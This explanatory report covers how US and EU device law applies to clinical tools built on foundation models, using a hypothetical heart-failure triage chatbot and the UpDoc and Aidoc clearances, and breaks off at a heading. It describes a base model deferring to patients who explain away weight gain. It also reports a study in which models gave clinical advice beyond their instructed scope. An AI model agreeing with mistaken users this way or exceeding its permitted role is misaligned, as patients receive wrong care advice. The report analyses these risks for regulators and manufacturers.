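# Medical device regulation when clinical tools are built on general foundation models

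## Foundation models, medical devices and the rules that apply to them

In the United States, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices there, has authorised products that use artificial intelligence since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most of these products rely on predictive models, which companies train to do only one narrow job, such as measuring tumours on scans, as Sandalow, Adams and Loud explain in *FDA Oversight* (2025).

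More recently, companies have begun to build clinical tools on foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are examples. The foundation model under a tool is its base model, and the company that trains and supplies it is the model developer. The company that puts the finished tool on the market is the manufacturer. According to FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, these are usually different firms, and the developer does not generally intend the foundation model itself to be a device. Device law therefore applies to the finished tool, and the manufacturer is responsible for all of it, including the base model.

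Before release, the manufacturer has to produce clinical validation, which is evidence that the finished device does its intended clinical job for its intended users and patients. Manufacturers and those who assess their devices also face the harder question of whether this evidence can reveal tendencies that come from a base model the manufacturer does not control.

### How a clinical tool is put together

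Suppose a company builds a tool for people with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up in the body. Sudden weight gain is often an early sign at home of this buildup. Each morning the tool asks in a chat for the patient's weight and symptoms, then tells the patient to carry on as usual, call the clinic or go to hospital. It runs on another company's model over the internet. A patient wrongly told to carry on may get worse at home, and one told too often to go to hospital may stop following the tool's advice.

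A base model alone would not do this job reliably. The manufacturer adds several layers around it.

| Layer | What it does in the heart-failure tool | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Produces the text of each reply | Model developer |
| Further training | Adjusts the model with sample conversations between nurses and patients | Manufacturer picks the samples; the developer often runs the training and sets its limits |
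| Instructions | Set the questions, the three permitted answers and the weight gain that should prompt a call | Manufacturer |
| Retrieved documents | Supply the patient's recent weights, medicines and the clinic's protocol | Manufacturer and clinic |
| Filters | Block or replace unsuitable text on its way in or out | Manufacturer and developer, each with its own |
| Interface | Shows the chat, the warnings and a button that dials the clinic | Manufacturer |

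Suppose a patient types that she is up two kilos since Sunday but feels fine. The manufacturer's server looks up her weights for the past week, adds them to the standing instructions and the conversation so far, and sends all of this to the developer's computers. The base model generates a reply piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities it learned in training. A filter checks that the reply contains one of the three permitted answers, and the phone displays it. Most of the manufacturer's layers either feed text to the base model or screen the text that comes back. Only further training changes the model itself, and it starts from tendencies that the developer's training has already produced.

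Any of this can change after release. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists models, prompts (the instructions), retrieval strategies and guardrails (the filters) among the components through which a generative AI-enabled device may change.

The manufacturer can inspect its own layers line by line, but it sees much less of the base model. FDA observed in 2024 that training sets are so large that the model's developers typically cannot know everything in them, and that a manufacturer may find it hard to get details of the model's architecture, training method or data. The agency compared this to using ordinary off-the-shelf software, where the manufacturer gives up control of the software's life cycle but "still bears the responsibility for the continued safe and effective performance"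 of the device.

### Locked and adaptive models

Once in use, a locked model changes only if someone deliberately replaces or retrains it. An adaptive model, which FDA also calls "unlocked", keeps learning or changing after release. As of November 2024, the agency had not authorised any unlocked devices.

A locked model can still give different answers to the same question, because software usually picks each piece of text partly at random, using probabilities the model computes. Our heart-failure patient might send the same message twice and get two different wordings, or occasionally two different recommendations.

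A more awkward problem is that the foundation model's developer controls when the model changes. As FDA noted, whether a foundation model is locked or unlocked depends on how its developer chooses to deploy it. Suppose the heart-failure tool requests its base model by a general product name, which points to version 4.1. Overnight, the developer releases version 4.2 and points the name to that version instead. Both versions are locked, and neither has learned anything from a patient. But the tool's replies now come from a different model, though nobody at the manufacturer decided to change it.

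Version pinning, or fixing the device to one named version, prevents the overnight switch, but the developer still decides when to retire that version. The developer may also change its own filters, or the software that runs the model, without changing the version number. The word "locked" in a supplier's description therefore doesn't guarantee that nothing will change. A reviewer also needs to know who can replace the model and how the manufacturer would find out.

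### FDA's classes and routes

FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, pose the least risk and need only general controls, which apply to all devices and include registration, adverse event reporting and a quality management system. Class II devices also need special controls, which FDA tailors to the type of device and which may include performance standards, patient registries or specific labelling. According to FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, Class III covers devices that support or sustain life and those whose risks general and special controls cannot adequately contain. Most AI devices so far have been Class II.

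Manufacturers can bring a device to market by three main routes. The most common is the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. This often requires no clinical trial. FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains that a new type of device without a predicate goes into Class III automatically, whatever its risk. If the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can file a De Novo request, arguing that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If FDA agrees, it creates a new device type in Class I or II, and later manufacturers can use the device as their predicate, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. If FDA declines, the device stays in Class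 III and the manufacturer may not sell it. The third route, premarket approval, is the most demanding. It applies to Class III devices and requires robust clinical evidence.

For the heart-failure tool, the choice between a 510(k) and a De Novo request would depend on whether a suitable predicate exists. An older app that gave the same patients a fixed questionnaire might have the same intended use. But it could not serve as a predicate if the new tool's technology raised different questions of safety and effectiveness, and a chat tool that composes its own replies could well raise them.

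Under all three routes, FDA assesses the device at one point in time. The Congressional Research Service points out that this scheme assumes the device will then stay largely the same. That assumption does not fit well with a product whose base model another firm may replace several times a year. Significant changes generally need a further submission unless they fall under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a plan of future changes that FDA authorises along with the device.

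Generative AI devices have little regulatory precedent. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but not yet a "generative AI-enabled" one, the agency's term for a device that depends on a model producing new text, images or other content. FDA had given several products that use generative AI breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. One of them is a patient-facing application from RecovryAI.

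On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions to the public in it. Comments were due by 19 October, and patients, healthcare providers and device firms submitted hundreds of them, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The discussion paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and formal policy may be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

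### The European rules

The European Union has no central agency that authorises devices as FDA does. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR, Regulation 2017/745) sorts devices into four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III) according to their "intended purpose", the EU's term for intended use. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer itself declares that the device meets the rules. For Class IIa and above, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines its technical documentation, including clinical evidence, with more scrutiny for higher classes. Once it has the certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the EU.

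Under the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws that the Act lists, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The MDR is on the list, so in practice AI devices from Class IIa upwards are high-risk. Their manufacturers will have to meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy in addition to the MDR's own. These requirements have been postponed by an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products.

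The device industry had wanted more than a delay, and its trade association had asked legislators to apply the AI requirements through device law alone. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that industrial AI received an exemption but medical devices did not. The question remains open, because a European Commission proposal of December 2025 would make device law the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models already extends regulation beyond the device manufacturer. It covers foundation models and has placed duties on their developers since August 2025.

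### Inherited dispositions

An inherited disposition is a tendency that a device gets from its base model, such as agreeing with mistaken users. Suppose the patient who has gained two kilos blames the salty meal she had on Saturday. A nurse would probably ask about her breathing and still want her to call. A device whose base model tends to agree with users may accept her explanation and output "carry on as usual", although the manufacturer never trained or instructed it to defer to patients about their weight.

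This differs from an ordinary error rate, which is the share of cases in which the device gets the answer wrong. As an invented example, suppose the manufacturer tests the tool on 1,000 conversations and finds wrong advice in 20, a rate of 2%. If the errors are scattered at random, every patient runs about the same small risk. But suppose 25 of the 1,000 test patients explained their weight gain away, and all 20 errors were among those 25. The overall rate is still 2% (0.025 × 0.8), but the rate for patients who explain the gain away is 80%. If one patient in five does so at home, the tool will give wrong advice in 16% of conversations (0.2 × 0.8), eight times the rate in the manufacturer's file. The errors will also tend to affect the same people repeatedly, since a patient who blames the salt one day may well blame it again the next.

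The difference is partly one of degree. A test that included enough such patients and counted their errors separately would show the disposition as a high error rate in that group. But someone has to think of testing the group first, and the manufacturer did not choose the training that makes the group matter. FDA made a similar point in 2024 when it said that bias in foundation models may be especially difficult for makers of individual products to identify or mitigate, because developers train these models on large amounts of data that they may not control well.

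Whether an inherited disposition is harmful depends on the task. A tendency to recommend a doctor at the slightest doubt may suit a general chatbot, but in the heart-failure tool it could send stable patients to hospital. Other devices built on the same base model may share the disposition. A new version of that model may strengthen it, weaken it or introduce a different one, even if the device manufacturer has not changed its own instructions.

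## Deciding whether the tool is a medical device and how risky it is

American and European device law both start from what a company intends its product to do. The technology inside matters less, so a product can be a medical device even if another product built on the same base model is not.

### The American test

Under FDA's regulations, intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. In 2024 FDA said that evidence of this intent can include the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A disclaimer such as "not medical advice" is therefore relevant but does not determine the intended use on its own.

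Congress has removed some software from the device definition through section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. One exclusion covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide about a patient's care. The latest version of FDA's guidance on it, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. To escape the definition, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

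1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
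4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's input data. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. In its examples, software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings fails Criterion 1. A heart-failure tool that uses daily readings also fails to qualify, but Criterion 1 is not among the reasons FDA gives, so daily weights would probably pass that criterion.

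FDA has relaxed its approach to Criterion 3. Its 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave the professional one specific answer instead of a list of options. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that this language is gone, though FDA still holds that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the criterion. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, which means the software remains a device but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against it. One example is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA will regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

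Criterion 4 may be the hardest to meet for a tool built on a foundation model. FDA recommends that developers, even those of proprietary software, explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm and what data they used, so that doctors can judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own. In one of FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because the doctor cannot learn how the developers kept their training and test data apart, or which variables influenced the result. A manufacturer that cannot get such details about its base model could face the same objection. It would have a better case if the tool showed the relevant guideline and how the patient's record matched it, since the doctor could then check the recommendation without knowing much about the model.

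That argument does not work for urgent decisions, because FDA assumes the professional will not have time to check. It cites the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions (automation bias), which grows under time pressure.

The exclusion also does not cover tools aimed at patients. FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Under separate policies, FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient software, and in 2024 it suggested that these policies might extend to generative tools that produce reminders or help people with chronic diseases track their health.

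### The European test

Under the MDR, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The evidence for the intended purpose is the label, instructions, sales material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation, so a sentence on a sales page can be enough to bring a product under the regulation.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities, explains when software counts as a medical device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) in its guidance MDCG 2019-11, revised in June 2025. Broadly, software qualifies if it has a medical purpose of its own, does more than store, transmit or simply search data, and works for the benefit of individual patients. The MDR has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support, so a tool that shows doctors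 its reasoning may need a notified body's certificate in Europe even if it needs no authorisation in the United States.

Rule 11 of the MDR then sets the class:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
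- Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa, or Class IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in Class I.

Read literally, the first of these provisions would put a lot of software in Class III, because many medical decisions can occasionally cause a death. The MDCG's guidance instead classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software's information is used to diagnose or treat, to drive the next step in care, or only to inform. Under this guidance, Class III applies only to software used to diagnose or treat in a critical situation.

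### Why a general model usually escapes, and what a claim changes

A company that sells a model for writing, programming and answering all kinds of questions has not given it a medical purpose, so the model is generally not a device in the United States. The MDR's recitals also exclude general-purpose software, even when people use it in a healthcare setting. Developers reinforce this position by telling users not to base clinical decisions on the model. Members of the public increasingly do so anyway, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

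Suppose a firm licenses a general foundation model, adds a chat window and advertises that the product "tells people with heart failure when to seek care". The product has a medical intended use, even if the model is identical to the one its developer sells for drafting emails. The firm is therefore a medical device manufacturer, with a manufacturer's regulatory obligations.

The line is harder to draw when a model developer offers its own health product without claiming to diagnose anyone. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, is already an unregulated device because its intended use includes diagnosing from symptoms and referring people for care. They want FDA to intervene. The definition of intended use partly supports this argument, since a product's design and distribution count as evidence of intent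 alongside the company's statements. But if likely use were enough to prove intent, almost any capable chatbot would be a device, and FDA has not read the law that way.

### When the base model goes beyond the stated use

Claiming a narrow use for a tool does not stop the general model underneath from producing output beyond that use. FDA illustrated the problem in 2024 with an app that lets the user enter a herb and a drug, looks up whether the literature reports an interaction between them, and summarises what it finds. FDA generally exercises enforcement discretion for such an app when it runs on conventional software.

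If the app used a generative model, it might answer the same query by reporting an interaction that nobody has observed, or it might miss a real one. FDA thought that the product might still not be a device in that case, but that generation had added risk to a product meant to provide access to known information. The app might instead find an interaction and direct the patient to a different combination of herb and drug. That is treatment advice, a device function that the manufacturer never claimed and FDA never reviewed.

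The heart-failure tool could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the patient asks whether she should take an extra water tablet, and the tool replies that she should call the clinic and take the extra tablet in the meantime. The filter lets the reply through because it contains one of the three permitted answers. The patient has then received a dosing instruction from a product that its maker intended only to direct her to the right level of care.

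Gary Weissman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues tested how easily general models produce output that fits the device definition in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, published in npj Digital Medicine in March 2025. Weissman describes the design in a Penn LDI interview, *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. The team wrote prompts in which a clinician describes a case and asks for advice, then asks for more as the case develops. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 one or several examples of answers that would keep software outside the definition. Because the models' answers vary, they ran every combination of inputs five times.

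Both models still gave device-like advice in many clinical settings, especially in time-critical cases. For a likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. They also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which requires a trained clinician.

These results are a poor guide to how often current models would do the same. GPT-4 and Llama-3 date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions much better. The test also predates FDA's 2026 guidance, which extends enforcement discretion to some single recommendations to clinicians, but not to emergency advice. In addition, the study relied on prompts alone, whereas a manufacturer can add filters or restrict what the interface displays. Still, the study gives reviewers good reason not to accept an instruction in the prompt as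 proof that a tool stays within its intended use. The manufacturer should show this by testing the finished configuration, and repeat the test when the base model changes.

### FDA's two-axis risk grid

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA proposed a grid for comparing the risks of generative functions. One axis measures how independently the function acts, and the other measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on an incorrect output.

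Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis. The first is non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event. The second is information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. In the other two, the function itself acts, for example by prescribing a drug, either under a professional's supervision or fully autonomously.

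The consequences axis runs from limited to severe, and it can outweigh the first axis. A tool that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that autonomously starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke. Advice can also rank high without any autonomy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice on adjusting a patient's basal insulin high.

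Several other factors can affect how a function is classified. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering whether a function is riskier when its user is a patient, who may be less able to tell that an output is wrong, and it recognises that a conversation can become more directive over time. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive. FDA also counts unnecessary escalation as a harm, so sending everyone to hospital would not make a tool safe.

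The grid's main purpose would be to set how much evidence FDA expects, with more expected for riskier functions. Wilson Sonsini notes that it does not determine whether a function is a device, and Covington finds it unclear how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model providers, supports the two axes in principle. But in comments filed on 19 October, it objected that neither manufacturers nor FDA reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a device on them. It argued that the boundary between non-directive and action-directing information is not self-evident, and that FDA has explained only what does not make an output less directive. It asked for objective criteria with worked examples from different clinical fields. Without these, it said, companies may describe similar devices differently,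 or design products around a boundary instead of the actual risk.

For example, the heart-failure tool's message "Call the clinic today" clearly directs action. The message "Your weight is up two kilos, and gains like this often mean fluid" gives no instruction, but many patients would call the clinic after reading it. Two careful reviewers could disagree about how to classify the second message, and the base model may produce either wording for the same patient.

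The Chamber also opposes treating patient-facing functions as riskier merely because a patient uses them. It would instead assess risk by the steps between the output and the clinical action, including any review by a qualified person. This is a reasonable refinement, but it would not lower the assessed risk of a tool whose advice the patient acts on alone at home.

### Classifying the heart-failure tool

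The result depends heavily on which version of the tool the company sells. The table compares three versions that could all run on the same base model.

| Version | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stores daily weights and reminds the patient to weigh herself | FDA probably would not enforce device requirements | Probably not a device |
| Shows a clinician the guideline treatments for the patient's stage of heart failure | Not a device, if the clinician can check the basis | Device, Class IIa or higher |
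| Tells the patient to carry on, call the clinic or go to hospital | Device that FDA regulates, probably Class II | Device, probably Class IIb |

The third version, the one described so far, fails Criterion 3 in the United States because its user is a patient. It might still be a regulated device if it sent the advice to a nurse instead. FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that helps professionals manage heart failure by predicting hospitalisation from daily readings, on the grounds that its output is specific and supports time-critical decisions.

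FDA will likely place the tool in Class II if it accepts that special controls can manage the risk. The developer would more likely file a De Novo request than a 510(k), because FDA indicated in 2024 that a conventional device would probably not be a suitable predicate for a generative one, even if both have the same intended use.

In Europe, the tool starts in Class IIa because it provides information for treatment decisions. However, wrong advice to carry on as usual could let fluid build up until the patient needs hospital care, a serious deterioration that points to Class IIb. The MDCG's approach also gives Class IIb, which it assigns to software that drives care in a critical situation. Triage counts as driving the next step in care, and the international framework the MDCG draws on treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional support.

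A notified body could still argue for Class III, since untreated heart failure can kill and no clinician sees the answer before the patient does. The manufacturer would benefit from raising the question before it designs its clinical study. In either class, the tool needs a notified body's certificate and will count as high-risk under the AI Act.

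## Deciding how much of the clinical task to give the base model

Two tools with the same intended use can rely on the base model for very different amounts of the clinical task. The manufacturer of the heart-failure tool could let the model write the advice, or it could use the model only to talk to the patient while ordinary code determines the advice. This choice largely determines how a disposition inherited from the base model could affect a patient, and the manufacturer controls it even if it has no control over the base model's training.

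### Three designs

In a rules-decide design, the base model converses with the patient and turns what they type into structured facts, such as "weight: 82 kg" or "breathless: yes". Fixed rules then work out the advice from those facts. In a closed-output design, the manufacturer trains the model further so that it returns only items from a fixed list, such as "suspected appendicitis". In an open-text design, the model's own sentences are the clinical output.

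| Design | How an inherited disposition can reach the patient | What the design costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules decide | The model passes wrong or incomplete facts to the rules | The tool cannot handle anything the rules do not foresee |
| Closed output | The model leans towards the wrong item on the list | The tool cannot explain itself or report anything off the list |
| Open text | The model's advice is wrong, badly weighted or incomplete | The manufacturer has far more possible outputs to test |

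The heart-failure tool described so far has an open-text design, which is how advice about an extra water tablet could get past its filter.

Suppose the manufacturer switches to fixed rules, including one that triggers the advice "call the clinic" whenever weight has risen by two kilos in a week. The patient who blames her salty meal now gets the right advice, because the rule has no input for meals. But if she types, "I'm up two kilos, but I'd just had dinner, so call it one," a model that tends to agree with users may record one kilo, and she will then get the advice to carry on. Asking her to confirm the figure would not help, because she suggested it. Connected scales would solve this problem by sending the weight straight to the rules, but the model would still have to judge whether "a bit puffed on the stairs, but that's my age" counts as breathlessness.

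A closed-output version could return only "carry on", "call" or "hospital", so it could never recommend an extra tablet. It could still treat the salty meal as an explanation and return "carry on", because restricting the list of answers does not change how the model chooses among them.

The rules-decide version is the safest of the three against a persuasive patient, but also the least helpful. If a patient's weight reading went up because she was wearing winter boots, it would tell her to call the clinic. If she asked about taking ibuprofen, it could only refer her to someone else. An open-text version could ask about the boots and warn her that ibuprofen can make heart failure worse.

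### UpDoc: a conversation in front of a dose calculator

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA cleared it (K253281) on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the submission. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud application made up of a Conversation Service (the "UpDoc Agent") and a Clinical Service.

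The clinician first enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the algorithm for adjusting the dose. The patient then enters glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken manually, or tells the agent about them by voice or text. A connected glucose meter can also send readings directly. The cloud application calculates the insulin instructions from the clinician's settings.

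The company's summary, attached to the clearance letter from FDA (2025), describes further limits. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, one adjustment cannot change the dose by more than 20%. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This protects patients from a dose increase when something new is wrong. But read literally, the rule could also lock out a patient who mentions a cold.

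According to the company, UpDoc does not interpret symptoms and only lets patients log whether they are present. That would be accurate if patients ticked a box, but in a chat the software has to decide whether "a bit sweaty, probably the weather" reports a symptom of low blood sugar. The lock works only if the software treats the remark as a symptom. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the regulatory consultancy Innolitics identifies this kind of error as the main risk, since the model is more likely to extract or pass on the wrong facts than to invent a dose.

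The model could also introduce an error when it communicates a result that other software calculated. In a patent that Innolitics reviewed, an algorithm calculates the dose and a conversational agent then speaks it. The cleared product may not work as the patent describes, but if it does, the manufacturer could reduce the risk by having the agent read out a fixed template with the number filled in.

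#### The predicate and the evidence

UpDoc's predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which also calculates insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes but has patients enter their data by keypad. FDA's comparison table lists only one difference between the devices, the insulins they support. The company's summary also mentions voice and chat entry, symptom reporting and the lock. FDA classifies both devices as drug dose calculators, under a regulation originally written for lung-function calculators. Innolitics points out that this regulation has no detailed list of special controls, unlike many regulations that FDA has created through De Novo requests.

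FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, even though it had doubts in 2024 about conventional predicates for generative devices. Innolitics thinks the likely reason is UpDoc's narrow, rule-bound dosing function. This is plausible, but FDA does not discuss the question in its summary.

The decision summary has "Not applicable" under both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies". The company did submit software tests, cybersecurity tests, and usability studies with patients and clinicians, and FDA found the usability and software evidence adequate. But the company ran no clinical tests, and the summary gives no figures, such as how often the Conversation Service recorded patients' statements correctly.

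This may be enough for the dose calculation, since a tester can check the arithmetic without involving a patient. The conversation is harder to check without a patient, and it is the part most exposed to dispositions inherited from the base model. The company may have given FDA accuracy data in its confidential software file, but a reviewer looking for a precedent cannot see that file.

An earlier randomised trial at Stanford tested a related technology, a voice-based conversational system for adjusting insulin. Digital Health Insights reports that it improved insulin adherence and blood sugar control and shortened the time patients took to reach the best dose. But the trial ended in December 2022, three months before UpDoc was founded and before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it provides little evidence of how a newer base model behaves in the cleared app.

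#### The changes FDA authorised in advance

FDA also cleared a PCCP for UpDoc. The decision summary announces six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's summary also gives five:

- default settings and clinical definitions, such as the target range for fasting glucose or what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar
- references to insulin products, including newly approved ones
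- dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting and sliding scales
- the interface, including added languages such as Spanish and Mandarin
- ways of entering data, such as Apple HealthKit or voice commands

Every change must keep the insulin dosing deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose, and must not alter the core clinical decisions. The updated software must pass all its automated tests, and imported data must exactly match manually entered values.

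Replacing the base model is not on the list, so UpDoc would have to assess separately whether that change needed a new submission. Some of the listed changes could also affect what the model does. Adding Mandarin requires only translation if patients just read instructions and tap buttons, but if they can also chat in Mandarin, the model must recognise their symptoms in that language. If it did so less accurately, the deterministic dosing rules would not reveal the errors, because they calculate the dose from the recorded facts whether or not those facts are right.

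#### The company's "first" claim

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for the first software device "that uses patient-facing large language models". Neither FDA's decision summary nor the company's summary mentions a large language model, which is a foundation model that works mainly with text. Innolitics notes that the public record also omits the model's version, instructions and settings. In 2024, the trade publication Healthcare IT News reported that UpDoc's technology used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, but the cleared version may use different ones.

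The announcement also describes a broader product than the one in FDA's documents. In the company's example, the platform detects that a patient's glucose is drifting, adjusts the insulin, triggers a follow-up test and documents everything in the health record. The clearance covers insulin instructions under a clinician's plan.

On the day of the announcement, Innolitics was unsure whether it concerned K253281 or a newer clearance. Two law firm articles, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, have since connected the announcement to the December decision, probably correctly. The statement that the device contains a language model still comes from the company. Another manufacturer can cite UpDoc to show that FDA accepted voice and chat entry in front of a fixed dose calculator, but the public record doesn't show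 what evidence FDA required about the model.

### Aidoc: a foundation model with a fixed list of findings

Aidoc, an Israeli company, makes software that checks CT scans for urgent problems and alerts radiologists so they can look at those scans sooner. On 7 January 2026, the FDA cleared its CARE Multi-triage CT Body device (K252970), which looks for 11 findings, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture (FDA, 2026). On 26 March, the FDA cleared a second CARE device (K253578) for four more: a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a fractured or dislocated shoulder.

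Each device uses a locked algorithm that Aidoc fine-tuned from a locked foundation model, which FDA's documents do not name. The foundation model appears to be Aidoc's own CARE1, which the company had credited for an earlier rib-fracture device, according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026). If so, Aidoc is both the model developer and the manufacturer, and no supplier can replace the model without Aidoc's knowledge. A company that licenses its base model can learn from how Aidoc limited the outputs, but it will not have the same control over the model.

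For each finding, Aidoc's software either sends an alert with a preview image or does nothing. It receives only scans, so a tendency to agree with users can't affect the result. A closed-output tool that reads patients' messages would not have this protection. Aidoc's software could still inherit weaknesses from the foundation model. If the model represents scans from a certain type of scanner poorly, for example, the software could detect several types of findings less accurately.

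Aidoc tested both devices in retrospective studies of scans from six US sites. Three senior radiologists determined which scans showed each finding. The test cases came from different periods or centres than the training cases, and Aidoc kept the test cases from the developers. Each finding had 280 test cases, about half of them positive.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software scores a random scan with the finding higher than a random scan without it. Sensitivity is the share of scans with the finding that the software flagged, and specificity is the share of scans without it that the software did not flag. Each range below runs from the lowest result for any finding to the highest.

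| | K252970 | K253578 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 11 | 4 |
| Different scans tested | 1,769 | 772 |
| AUC | 0.974 to 1.000 | 0.989 to 0.999 |
| Sensitivity | 94.0% to 99.3% | 94.8% to 97.8% |
| Specificity | 95.7% to 99.3% | 95.9% to 99.3% |
| Average time to alert | 45 seconds | 49.9 seconds |

All 15 findings met the goals Aidoc had set in advance, which were an AUC above 0.95 and at least 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The closed list made these strong results possible because Aidoc could define a right answer for every finding and count the errors, which is much harder with free text.

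Aidoc reports accuracy separately for each finding, so the results do not show how errors combine. The false alarm rates for the 11 findings in the first device add up to 26.6%. If ordinary scans resemble the study's negative cases and the software checks each scan for all 11 findings, 100 scans with none of them would produce about 27 false alerts. Those alerts would affect about 24 scans if the errors were independent, but fewer if the shared foundation model makes an unusual scan look abnormal in several ways. Missed findings could cluster in the same way. The study also reports the mix of ages, sexes and scanners, but not the accuracy for each group, so it would not reveal whether the software performs poorly on one scanner.

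The devices' role limits the harm from such errors, because a radiologist still reads every scan and the software does not move unflagged scans down the queue. The drawback is that Aidoc's software sends no alert for an urgent problem outside its list.

Adding a finding requires labelled scans and a new test, and perhaps a new submission. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database records that the agency did not authorise a PCCP for K252970. The clearance letter for K253578 does not mention one either, but UpDoc's letter does.

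Other cleared devices may also contain foundation models. Innolitics counted 14 candidates in May 2026, but only the two CARE summaries used the term "foundation model". Innolitics believes manufacturers choose familiar phrases such as "deep learning" partly to make substantial equivalence easier to show. Its count is generous, since for eight of the devices it relies on press releases, research papers or the device's general capabilities. Innolitics itself says that one of them, Paige Prostate, runs on an older kind of model. Still, a reviewer cannot assume a device has no foundation model just because its public summary does not mention one.

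### Prof. Valmed: open text with a European certificate

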